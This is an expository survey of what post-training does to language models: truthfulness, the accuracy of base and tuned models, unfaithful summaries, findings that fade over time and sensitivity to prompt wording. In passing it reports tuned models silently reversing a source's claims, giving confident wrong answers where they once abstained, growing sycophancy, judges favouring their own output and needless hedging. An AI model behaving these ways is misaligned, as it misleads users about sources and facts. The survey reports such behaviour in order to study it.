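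Yang and colleagues also sampled 128 answers to each question before training, and looked at the questions the models had first got wrong under greedy decoding. Training corrected about 84% of these errors when the right answer had appeared in at least 65 samples, about 52% when it had appeared in 9 to 16, and between 6% and 13% when it had never appeared. This pattern fits the formula. A model may still be able to produce an answer that never appears in 128 samples, since an answer with a probability of 0.001 would be missing 88% of the time. On SimpleQA, where the models started at 4% to 5% accuracy, none of the training methods helped.

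One of their results doesn't follow from the formula, which treats each prompt separately. Training only on questions that a model had never answered correctly in 128 samples produced 83% of the full improvement on the test questions, compared with 31% for questions it usually got right. Rare correct answers turned up during training, and reinforcing them improved recall of other facts. The puzzle experiments showed similar transfer. In almost every run, the model learned to switch either for all nine rules or for none. Tuning can therefore correct errors that no judge marked, if a shared habit causes them.

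### Selecting existing behaviour or teaching new behaviour

Researchers disagree about whether post-training mostly selects behaviour that a base model already has or teaches it something new. If it only selects, pretraining limits which errors tuning can remove.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning selects among solutions the base model can already produce. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models did better with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each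 had 128 attempts. To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the base model's working on 25 hard problems that it had sometimes answered correctly, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, extended the range of problems the trained model could solve.

Comparisons of the models' internals also support selection, at least for facts. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced activations one position at a time to find where a model retrieves the information it needs to judge a statement true or false. The resulting maps for the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B had correlations of at least 0.98. The direction in the activations that separates true from false statements was also very similar in the two versions, but the direction linked to refusing harmful requests had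 changed. Tuning did add something, since activations from the base model worked when inserted into the tuned one, but the reverse often failed.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures the length of the shortest program that adapts a model to do a task well. Strong performance often required a program of megabytes or gigabytes before post-training, but less than a kilobyte was enough afterwards. The paper presents this as support for the view that the abilities come from pretraining. However, a gigabyte program can contain a lot of information that the model didn't learn in pretraining, so the result supports this view less strongly than it seems to.

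The best evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model new strategies comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols one rule at a time, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final symbol. The harder problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within the token limit. Given 1,024 attempts at each of 80 problems, the pretrained model solved 17.5% of them and none at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts, because it had learned to combine several rules into one valid step. The combined steps were new, but the model had learned every rule in them during pretraining. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, a pretrained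 language model, to simplify logic circuits.

More informative rewards can also extend what a model learns. Clay and colleagues trained a model on a single competition problem that it solved 4% of the time. Its success rate rose to 10% with a reward only for the right final answer, and to 92% when another model gave partial credit for five intermediate results. This shows that the limit lies partly in all-or-nothing rewards, but the researchers built the partial credit from a known solution, so the reward contained much information about the answer. When they first trained the model to avoid the right answer, it stayed at 0% even with partial credit.

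Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a new capability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning inherently elicits or creates capabilities, and that the test should be whether training expands what the model can reach. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the answer depends on the starting model. If the model already samples complete solutions, training amplifies them. If it has the separate skills but rarely combines them, training can teach the combination, provided that some complete solutions appear or someone supplies examples. If it lacks the skills, it needs other training first. In Qu's experiments on three small models, some that had mastered every skill still failed to improve because they never sampled a complete solution. *Post-Training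 with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when only final results are rewarded, a large improvement on the base model can in the worst case require an exponential number of scored answers.

Most of the popular misconceptions described in earlier sections fall into the first group of this division, because the correction already appears in some of the model's output. Mistakes in arithmetic and logic can fall into the second. A birthday that the training text never gave falls into the third, so someone has to supply the date. However, most of the evidence in the dispute comes from mathematics and code with checked answers, so it shows only indirectly what human preferences can teach.

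### How post-training has changed since 2022

People now make far fewer of the judgements. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the DPO data for Olmo 3, which include 125,000 pairs labelled without comparing the answers. Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer in each pair and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one, on the assumption that the larger model's answer would be better. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs.

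The contrast between the two answers in each pair seems to matter more than the quality of the preferred answer. When Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned their model on the preferred answers alone, its scores fell on every test, but DPO on the full pairs raised them. The best results came from DPO followed by reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its open models, describes a procedure that differs more from InstructGPT's. DeepSeek first trains separate specialist models, each with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. For tasks that are easy to check, rules and test cases provide the rewards. For other tasks, the model in training grades answers itself against written criteria. This replaces the kind of reward model that InstructGPT used, which needs many human judgements and outputs only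 a number. Reinforcement learning improves the model's grading along with its answers, so DeepSeek needs only a small set of human annotations. Finally, DeepSeek uses distillation to combine the specialists into one model.

The formula for the optimum applies to any source of reward, but the source determines which errors become less likely. A program that checks multiplication will penalise every wrong product, including those a tired contractor would miss, but it cannot check whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. For such questions developers still depend on human or AI judges, and an AI judge trained on much the same web text as the model may favour the same false answers.

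Rewards for correct answers may also be removing some human biases. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares models' behaviour with people's in a large collection of psychology experiments. Tuned models resembled people less than their base models did in every area, especially reasoning and language processing, and the gap was wider in newer generations. The paper suggests, as a possible explanation, that base models reproduce human heuristics and biases, which training for correct reasoning then overwrites. Itzhak and colleagues (2023) had found that the certainty effect and belief bias were stronger after tuning, but they tested only a few biases, in older models.

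## Whether tuned models make fewer false statements

Tuned models usually repeat fewer common misconceptions than their base models, and the first well-known tuned model also made up less information when it worked from a supplied text. Early reports overstated part of this improvement, and the improvement doesn't extend to every task. Some tuned models give a wrong answer where a base model gave no answer, and some misreport a source that conflicts with what they have learned.

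### What InstructGPT improved

OpenAI's contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Their preferences depended on accuracy and much else, including whether the model answered the prompt at all.

The contractors also marked whether an answer contained invented content. Ouyang and colleagues report the results for closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a text or answering questions about it, where the answer should contain only information from the input. InstructGPT invented something in 21% of these answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The prompts came from real customers, but these tasks were a small part of what customers asked for. In OpenAI's data for the reward model, summaries, closed questions and extraction together made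 up about 9% of prompts, while open questions made up 12% and text generation 46%. The measure also counts anything that wasn't in the source, even if it was true.

InstructGPT scored about the same as GPT-3 on Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two tests for stereotypes, and it scored worse when the prompt asked it to be respectful. Each test consists of pairs of sentences, and Ouyang and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to the two sentences in each pair. They treated an even split as unbiased and measured evenness by entropy, which is 1 bit for a 50–50 split and 0.47 bits for 90–10. But this measure counts any strong preference as bias, including a preference for the sentence that contradicts the stereotype. The researchers found no clear pattern in the preferences and thought the model was simply more certain of its outputs with the respectful prompt.

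Tuning also changed the form of some errors. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, GPT-3 wrote that eating socks gives a taste of "the essence of enlightenment". InstructGPT also accepted the premise, but wrote that "some experts believe" the practice helps the brain, and added that no hard scientific evidence supported any of the theories. Its answer contains invented experts and is easier to mistake for information. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few prompts with false premises.

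InstructGPT could also be too cautious. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved. GPT-3 answered the same question by saying that the pumpkin was a strong magnet. OpenAI had told its contractors to reward epistemic humility, so the reward model may have learned to favour hedging even where the answer is obvious. The researchers picked both prompts to illustrate these faults and did not count how often the faults occurred.

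### How much more truthful InstructGPT was

Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT's results on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In the introduction, they write that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often as GPT-3". In the results section, which relies on human graders, they call the gains "small but significant". Lin and colleagues had rated 18% of GPT-3's answers both truthful and informative under their standard prompt, so doubling that rate would add 18 percentage points, which is more than a small gain.

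The introduction probably still describes the automatic scores, although Ouyang and colleagues don't confirm this. In the acknowledgements, they thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of TruthfulQA's creators, for pointing out that the automatic metrics overstated InstructGPT's gains. The human grades are the better evidence, and they support a modest improvement.

The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. On the questions that Lin and colleagues had not tested on GPT-3 beforehand, InstructGPT's advantage was a couple of percentage points smaller but still significant.

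Some of the gain in truthfulness depended on the prompt. When instructed to reply "I have no comment" if uncertain, InstructGPT tended to give truthful but uninformative answers instead of confident false ones, and GPT-3 was worse at this. Tuning made the model better at following an instruction to abstain, which doesn't require more factual knowledge.

Later tuned models provide stronger evidence. Calvo Figueras and colleagues found that the base Llama 3 70B answered 36% of questions truthfully in English, while the tuned version answered 67% truthfully. That gap is much too large to be sampling error, even with only 100 questions. The tuned model still gave false answers to a third of them.

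### When a wrong answer replaces no answer

A model can become more accurate and still make more false statements. Suppose a base model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and writes something irrelevant for the other 50. Its tuned version answers 60 correctly and 38 wrongly, and declines 2. Accuracy doubles, but the number of false statements nearly doubles too. The share of attempted answers that are wrong barely changes, from 40% to 39%.

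Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks that involve transforming information. They graded each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant, and ranked the questions by how difficult people would find them.

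Larger and more heavily tuned models gave more correct answers. They also avoided far fewer questions, but often gave plausible wrong answers where smaller or less tuned models had given none. People checking the answers often missed the errors. The models did better on questions that people find easy, but even the strongest made some mistakes on them, so a user couldn't trust a model on easy questions just because it had handled hard ones.

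The result is less clear as a comparison of base and tuned models. GPT-4 differs from GPT-3 in size and pretraining as well as tuning, so the differences between them can't all be attributed to tuning. A base model may also fail to answer because it isn't following the instruction, so a non-answer is weak evidence of caution. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 about the purpose of a list in a short program, it answered in only about half of its attempts, and in one it wrote four multiple-choice options instead. InstructGPT did answer, but its explanation wasn't quite correct. Zhou's grading would count the multiple-choice options as avoidant and InstructGPT's answer as incorrect, even though GPT-3 had expressed no doubt.

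The change still matters to someone who relies on the output, because a slightly wrong explanation is easier to mistake for a correct answer than a list of options is. The problem also persists in models newer than those Zhou and colleagues tested. In the 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 44% of the obscure factual questions, though current models differ widely in how often they guess. InstructGPT's response to "I have no comment" suggests that tuning doesn't have to stop models from abstaining. Whether it does depends on what the developers reward and what the prompt permits.

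### Mathematics tests that favour the base model

Base models sometimes score higher than tuned ones even when the test counts only right answers. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on mathematics problems, using model families that range from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base Llama 3 70B scored 90.8% without worked examples and the tuned version about 58%. The gap for Kimi-K2, the trillion-parameter model, was 31 points.

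These scores are pass@20, so one right answer in 20 attempts is enough. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would score 88%. Pass@20 also favours varied answers, which tends to help base models, as in the comparison by Yue and colleagues. It is therefore a poor guide to how often a user who reads only one answer would get a wrong one.

Munjal and colleagues also generated attempts differently for the two groups of models. For base models, they started each attempt with a different one of the most probable first tokens and then decoded greedily. For tuned models, they sampled at random, which can produce 20 similar solutions. They left a comparison with identical sampling to future work, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the sampling method.

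Putting eight worked examples in the prompt removed most of the gap. The tuned Llama 3 70B then scored 91.5%, against 95.4% for the base version. Munjal and colleagues infer that tuned models depend more on examples to reason well. But eight examples can hardly have taught the model school mathematics. They more likely showed it how to set out a solution and state the result. If so, part of the original gap came from the format or from the software that extracted the answers.

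Their own check on Math-500, a harder set of problems, shows that such effects can be large. They graded the same answers with a standard program and with Math-Verify, which handles mathematical notation differently.

| Model | Base, standard grader | Tuned, standard grader | Base, Math-Verify | Tuned, Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 88.8% | 78.0% | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 52.6% | 59.8% | 53.2% | 56.8% |
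| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.8% | 95.2% | 86.0% | 89.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 93.8% | 94.2% | 89.0% | 88.6% |

Changing the grader cut the base model's lead from 10.8 points to 0.8 for Qwen3-14B and reversed the order of the base and tuned versions for Kimi-K2. Tuning helped small models much more clearly on this test, raising the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3's score from 29.0% to 67.2%.

Munjal and colleagues also used MedCalc, a test with more than 1,000 clinical calculations, and the base model scored higher than the tuned one in six of eight pairs. These results may be unreliable. According to the paper's text, Qwen3-0.6B was the only model whose tuned version did better, but in the results table its base version leads by 12 points, and the tuned version leads only for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3.1. The base versions of Llama 3 3B and SmolLM 3B have the largest leads, at 33 and 23 points. These two base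 models' scores match to two decimal places in six of the seven categories, which suggests a copying error in at least one row.

The study is evidence that a default test can underrate either kind of model, but it doesn't show that tuning made the large models worse at mathematics.

### Knowledge of population statistics

Pretraining teaches base models to match the frequencies of text, which doesn't necessarily make them better suited than tuned models to questions about how common things are. For example, how often people write about teenagers using marijuana may differ greatly from how many teenagers use it.

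Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested this knowledge against ten large sources of data on the US population, including surveys of health, drug use and household finances. They compared base and tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and 70B, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek 7B on 94 tasks about yes-or-no outcomes, such as the share of people with diabetes in groups defined by two to five characteristics.

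A model's score is based on the sum of the absolute differences between its probabilities and the real ones, compared with the sums for two uninformed strategies. One strategy always answers 50%, and the other always answers 0% or 100%, whichever is closer to the overall rate. A model that matches the better strategy scores 0, and a model that is statistically indistinguishable from the data scores 100.

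If the true rate in a group is 20%, for example, a model that answers 25% is off by 0.05 on "yes" and 0.05 on "no", a total of 0.10. Always answering 0% gives a total of 0.40, so the first model scores roughly 75. A model that answers 45% is off by a total of 0.50 and scores 0, because the researchers set negative scores to zero. Two models can therefore both score 0 even if one is much further from the true rate.

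In every family, the tuned model did as well as its base model or better overall, but all the scores were poor. Tuning raised the score from zero on some tasks and lowered the score on a smaller number, mostly in the DeepSeek and Gemma families. Plečko and colleagues conclude that tuning makes no substantial difference to this kind of knowledge.

The question format made more difference. In one format, the researchers asked whether a person aged 16 had ever used marijuana and took the model's probabilities for the letters beside "yes" and "no" as its estimate. In the other, they asked for the probability itself and had the model choose from a list of ranges such as 0–5%. On the tasks with several characteristics, the best average score was 17 in the first format and 33 in the second.

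The first format can penalise a model for answering sensibly. If 20% of a group have used marijuana, "no" is the best single answer about one of its members, but a model that gives "no" a probability of 100% scores 0. Tuning a model to concentrate probability on its best answer could therefore lower its score without changing the information it has learned.

The models did not seem well informed in either format. On 63 of the tasks, giving the overall national rate for every group scored 46. The researchers note that if that score counted as zero, every model they tested would score close to zero, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which did better than the open models.

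### Summaries that change the source

Tuning had reduced the content that InstructGPT added to a source. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, studied models that change what a source says. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, and each document presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in a pair differed only in the claim, which agreed with the model's existing knowledge or beliefs in one and conflicted with them in the other. The models had to summarise the document. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, even if a separate note said the claim was wrong.

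All the tuned models the researchers tested were less often faithful to the conflicting version, by 4 to 32 percentage points. To find out when this gap develops, they compared stages of Tülu 3, an open model family built on Llama 3.1.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 6.3 points | 26.1 points | 23.2 points |
| Tülu 3 70B | 4.2 points | 31.2 points | 31.4 points |

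The final stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, barely changed the gap. In OLMo 3 7B, the gap rose less at the DPO stage, from 5.0 to 11.3 points.

The type of error changed as well. On health misinformation, scientific misinformation and social bias, Tülu 3 70B summarized 91% of the conflicting documents faithfully after SFT and 36% after DPO. The main change was in the share of summaries that silently reported the opposite of the source, which rose from 6% to 47%. Hedging in these summaries rose slightly, from 2.3% to 4.9%, although Zahraei and colleagues write that DPO trained away the hedges that would have made a change visible.

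A summary that reverses a source's claim is a false statement about the source. The reversed claim may be true, since the source's claim was often false, but the summary would still mislead a reader who wants to know the original claim, perhaps to rebut it.

The evidence suggests that the gap comes more from the training data than from DPO itself. The researchers trained their own models from the base Llama 3.1 8B, with and without safety data. Removing the safety data made the DPO model 7.5 points more faithful on safety topics, but the overall gap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. Rebuilding the preference pairs so that the faithful summary was preferred cut the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. They had no models trained on the same data with a different preference method, so they could not test whether DPO is worse than the alternatives.

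Most of these comparisons start after SFT, so they don't show how the base model behaves. The researchers included a base model only for OLMo 3 7B, and they didn't ask it to write anything. They took summaries written by the final model and checked whether each earlier version gave a higher probability to the faithful ones. On safety topics, the base model favoured faithful summaries more strongly than the final model did, but on factual and subjective topics the reverse was true. Tuning therefore seems to have improved faithfulness in general but reduced it on safety topics, where developers most want a model to intervene.

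Prompts changed the size of the gap in ways that would be hard to predict. Asking Llama 3.1 70B to reason before summarising widened the gap from 26 to 41 points. An explicit instruction to be faithful helped most models but made five of fifteen worse. One of the five was Gemma 3 12B, which had often reported a claim accurately and added a separate disclaimer. The instruction banned such additions, and Gemma's faithfulness on safety and social topics fell by 26 points.

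The problem didn't depend on asking for a summary. On safety topics, the gap averaged 31 points when open models answered a question about the document in one sentence, and 33 when they had to choose whether the document supported a claim. The style of the source mattered more. Seven models were unfaithful to between 37% and 46% of 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, but they mostly softened the claim and almost never reversed it. The high rate of silent reversals may therefore be specific to documents written in the confident style of an institution.

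### Which weaknesses faded in newer models

Many of the faults documented in tuned models have since become rare. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend for each finding to estimate how much of the original effect remained by September 2026, and called the finding expired if a fifth or less was left.

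By this measure, 22 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had grown stronger. The expired ones were mostly failures of capability, such as miscounting letters, overlooking facts in the middle of a long text and inventing citations. Models also became much less likely to give up a correct answer when challenged. Hallucinations in specialist fields, invented names of software packages and some social biases weakened but did not disappear. The "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B fails to infer that B is A, also weakened without disappearing.

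Three effects grew. Models that act as judges favour their own output more strongly, models' praise follows the user's preference more closely, and "random" numbers are less evenly spread. Губайловский reported the study under the headline *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more"). The headline is too broad, because six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception had expired. According to the article, expired findings lasted about 16 months on average, with wide variation. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic within six weeks of the original report, while a stereotyped description of Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years.

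The study compares newer models with older ones rather than tuned models with their base models, so better pretraining, longer reasoning or changes in tuning could each explain why a fault faded. The trend can also hide exceptions, because Queen and Zou count a finding as expired even if the effect remains strong in some models.

Invented citations are the clearest case of improvement. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the citations in literature reviews by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) were fake. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented citations, although some other models still did. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on the study, Turner (2026) describes the rate in the leading models as at or approaching zero. Turner adds that academic publishing is slow to reflect such changes, citing an April 2026 paper that drew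 conclusions about generative AI from GPT-4o, a model released two years earlier.

Invented citations in the published literature nevertheless rose sharply after language models came into wide use. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 invented citations. The two results are compatible, because the audit covers text people produced with whatever models they had in 2025, including older and cheaper ones, and even a low error rate yields many false references when millions of people use the models. The invented references were scattered across many papers, and preprint moderation and journal review caught only a fraction of them.

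## Whether tuned models depend less on the wording of the prompt

Tuning lets people ask a model for something in plain words, without writing the start of a document for it to continue. A tuned model's answer can still change when someone rephrases the request, and by some measures it changes more than the base model's.

### Why wording matters to a base model

The prompt is evidence about what kind of text a base model is continuing, so two wordings of the same question can get different answers. Suppose forum posts answer a question with a myth 70% of the time, and textbooks do so 10% of the time. If the wording makes a forum post 20% likely and a textbook 80% likely, an optimal predictor gives the myth a probability of 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22. A more casual wording might swap those two likelihoods and raise the myth's probability to 0.58. Greedy decoding would then output the myth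 instead of the truth.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for a cause inside the models. At each layer, a model represents the prompt as a list of numbers, h. If two prompts with the same meaning have representations h₀ and h₁, the log probability of the next token differs between them by roughly the gradient (how fast the log probability changes with h) times h₁ − h₀. The difference can therefore be no larger than about

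‖gradient‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the two representations grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. Liu and Chu trained an image classifier for comparison, and it mostly moved pictures of the same kind closer together. They conclude that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart, which keeps the limit high.

The comparison is not quite exact, because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's representations to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 implies that they didn't do this for the language model. A high limit on the difference in output also doesn't show that the difference is large. Their better evidence comes from forcing the two representations to coincide at a chosen layer, which consistently reduced prompt sensitivity, though some reduction was to be expected. They also found that the template,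 the fixed words and layout around a question, usually affected the model's output scores more than the question did.

### Early findings on examples and formatting

Early studies concentrated on prompts with worked examples, the usual way to get answers from a base model. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Potsdam, reviews this work. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues described three biases that make predictions depend on the format and order of the examples. Models favour the label that most of the examples carry, the label of the last example, and common words. A prompt with three positive film reviews and one negative one therefore makes "positive" a more likely answer for the next review, and moving the negative review to the end makes it less likely.

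Zhao and colleagues measured the bias with an input that has no content, such as "N/A", and corrected for it. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 for "N/A" and 0.6 for a real review. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 for "positive" and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 for "negative", so the corrected answer is "negative".

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues varied only formatting that doesn't affect a prompt's meaning, such as separators, capitalization and spacing. The largest accuracy gap they found between equivalent formats was 76 percentage points, which is a poor guide to the typical gap. In a later study of 20 models and 39 tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues found that rewording the instructions could change which model performed best.

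### How researchers measure prompt sensitivity

The simplest measure of sensitivity to wording is the gap between a model's scores with its best and worst prompts. Sadrieh cites a result by Cao and colleagues in which the tuned Llama 2 70B scored 9% with its worst prompt and about 55% with its best. The gap can only grow as researchers try more prompts, so figures from studies with different numbers of prompts aren't comparable. Many studies report the standard deviation across prompts instead.

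Both measures miss changes that cancel out. If a model answers only the first of two questions correctly with prompt A and only the second with prompt B, it scores 50% with each and the gap is zero, although both answers depend on the prompt. Sadrieh calculated the gap separately for each question and compared the average with the overall gap. Across 11 datasets and four models, on average 54% of the question-level gap canceled out in the overall gap.

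Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, proposed an index based on probabilities. Take N prompts x₁ to x_N with the same meaning, and let y_j be the model's response to x_j and L_j its length in tokens. The sensitivity for this set is

ψ = [1 / N(N − 1)] Σ_i Σ_j (1/L_j) |ln [P(y_j|x_i) / P(y_j|x_j)]|,

and POSIX is the average of ψ over many sets. Suppose there are two prompts, each with a one-token response. The first response has a probability of 0.8 after its own prompt and 0.2 after the other, and the second has 0.6 and 0.15. Both ratios are 4, so ψ is ln 4, or about 1.39. A value of 0 would mean that swapping the prompts makes no difference. POSIX ignores whether the responses are correct, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer with the same confidence scores 0.

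A third measure is the share of the variation in a model's answers that comes from paraphrasing. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) samples several answers to each of several paraphrases of a question. The total variance is the average variance among answers to the same paraphrase plus the variance between the paraphrases' average answers, and the second term is the part that comes from paraphrasing.

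Suppose a question has two possible answers, coded 1 and 0, and we sample ten answers to each of two paraphrases. The first paraphrase gets nine 1s and the second gets three.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Variance within paraphrases | (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 2 | 0.15 |
| Variance between paraphrases | [(0.9 − 0.6)² + (0.3 − 0.6)²] / 2 | 0.09 |
| Total variance | 0.6 × 0.4 | 0.24 |
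| Share due to paraphrasing | 0.09 / 0.24 | 37.5% |

The two averages would differ a little by chance even if wording had no effect. Cox and colleagues estimate that chance alone would produce a share of one divided by the number of answers per paraphrase, which is 10% here. Because real answers are free text, the researchers turn each one into a point in space, with similar answers close together, and add up the variance over all dimensions.

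### Comparisons of base and tuned models

InstructGPT is the clearest example of tuning that reduced the need for careful prompts. Human judges rated GPT-3 lower than InstructGPT, and adding worked examples to GPT-3's prompt closed only part of the gap. InstructGPT's users therefore got some of the benefit of worked examples without having to write them. Zhou and colleagues, in *Nature*, also found that larger and more heavily tuned models were steadier when prompts were reworded, with some exceptions.

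Chatterjee and colleagues' results are mixed. They compared four base models with their tuned versions on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and open-ended requests from the Alpaca dataset. For each prompt, they made 20 versions with different templates and 20 paraphrases. The table gives POSIX for the base model, followed by the tuned model.

| Model | MMLU, templates | MMLU, paraphrases | Alpaca, templates | Alpaca, paraphrases |
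|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.12, 0.81 | 0.16, 0.14 | 0.20, 0.16 | 0.25, 0.66 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.11, 1.05 | 0.11, 0.13 | 0.15, 0.15 | 0.25, 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.22, 1.46 | 0.11, 0.13 | 0.22, 0.12 | 0.24, 0.30 |
| OLMo 7B | 1.67, 1.50 | 0.19, 0.83 | 0.37, 0.19 | 0.28, 0.63 |

Tuning mostly made the models less sensitive to the template, with Mistral on MMLU the main exception. But tuning made all four models more sensitive to paraphrases of open-ended requests, and spelling errors in those requests affected every tuned model more than its base model.

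The tuning data probably explain some of this. Chatterjee and colleagues tuned Llama 2 and Mistral on FLAN, which contains many multiple-choice questions in many templates. Template sensitivity on MMLU fell to 0.23 for Llama 2 and 0.67 for Mistral, well below both the base models and the developers' tuned versions. But the FLAN models were more sensitive than either of those versions to spelling errors and to paraphrasing of MMLU questions.

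Base models also gained more from a worked example. Adding one to the prompt reduced Mistral's template sensitivity on MMLU from 1.22 to 0.20 in the base version, but only from 1.46 to 1.39 in the tuned version. With one example in the prompt, the base model was less sensitive to the template than the tuned model in five of six comparisons on Llama 2 and Mistral.

POSIX may overstate the sensitivity of tuned models on open-ended requests. A model that concentrates its probability on one wording of an answer will give a very low probability to other wordings with the same meaning. Suppose a tuned model nearly always answers one prompt with "Paris" and a paraphrase of that prompt with "The capital is Paris". Its index will be high even though its answer hasn't changed. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that responses with the same meaning can have very different probabilities.

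Sadrieh reports that Jiuding Sun, Chantal Shaib and Byron Wallace found that tuned models consistently perform worse on valid instructions whose phrasing did not occur in the tuning data. This suggests that the models partly learn particular phrasings instead of a general ability to follow instructions.

*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025), from the group behind POSIX, tested whether the tuning loss contributes to a model's dependence on the wording of the prompt. Conventional supervised fine-tuning counts only the response tokens towards the loss. The researchers gave prompt and response tokens separate weights between 0 and 1. They tuned five base models, from 1 to 8 billion parameters, on three datasets with 35 combinations of weights, which made 525 tuned models.

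The conventional loss weights, 0 for the prompt and 1 for the response, gave the lowest prompt sensitivity (POSIX) in only one of the 15 pairings of model and dataset. Conventionally tuned models were often more sensitive than their base model, and this was true of Llama 3 8B on all three datasets. Lower response weights consistently reduced sensitivity. The researchers suspect that a full response weight encourages a model to memorise patterns in the responses, but they didn't test this directly. They measured sensitivity only on variants of Alpaca prompts, and Alpaca was also one of the three tuning datasets. They tested the tuned models after SFT, so the results don't show how preference tuning affects sensitivity.

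Cox and colleagues compared the base Llama 2 7B with Llama 2 Chat, its version tuned with RLHF, on 1,000 factual questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They sampled 12 answers per question. When they used two paraphrases with six answers each, paraphrasing accounted for 34% of the variance in the base model and 38% in the tuned model on TriviaQA. On Natural Questions, the shares were 26% and 32%. The share expected by chance was 17%. The tuned model had the higher share in all eight comparisons, but the difference shrank to about one percentage point when they used six paraphrases with two answers each.

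This difference may come partly from the formula. To avoid dividing by zero, Cox and colleagues added a small constant to the variance between paraphrases and twice that constant to the total variance. A question on which all 12 answers agree therefore gets a share of 50%, when it should count as perfectly stable. If they averaged the share over questions, a model whose answers are unanimous more often will look more sensitive to wording. A model that ignored wording entirely would score 34% if its answers were unanimous on 52% of questions, and 38% if they were unanimous on 64%.

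A second result doesn't depend on that constant. Cox and colleagues measured how well the variation in a model's answers predicted its errors, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. On TriviaQA, using six paraphrases instead of one raised the score from 79 to 84 for the tuned model, but only from 87.5 to 88 for the base model. New wordings evidently exposed uncertainty in the tuned model that repeating the same wording did not, which supports the conclusion that the tuned model was more sensitive to wording.

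### When supervised fine-tuning reduces sensitivity

Comparisons of finished models can't show what a particular stage of training changed. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, measured the same models before and after SFT on a single task, judging whether a passage was relevant to a search query. Choi used the models' scores to rank 100 passages per query. All the models had already been instruction-tuned, so the study concerns further fine-tuning, not the step from a base model.

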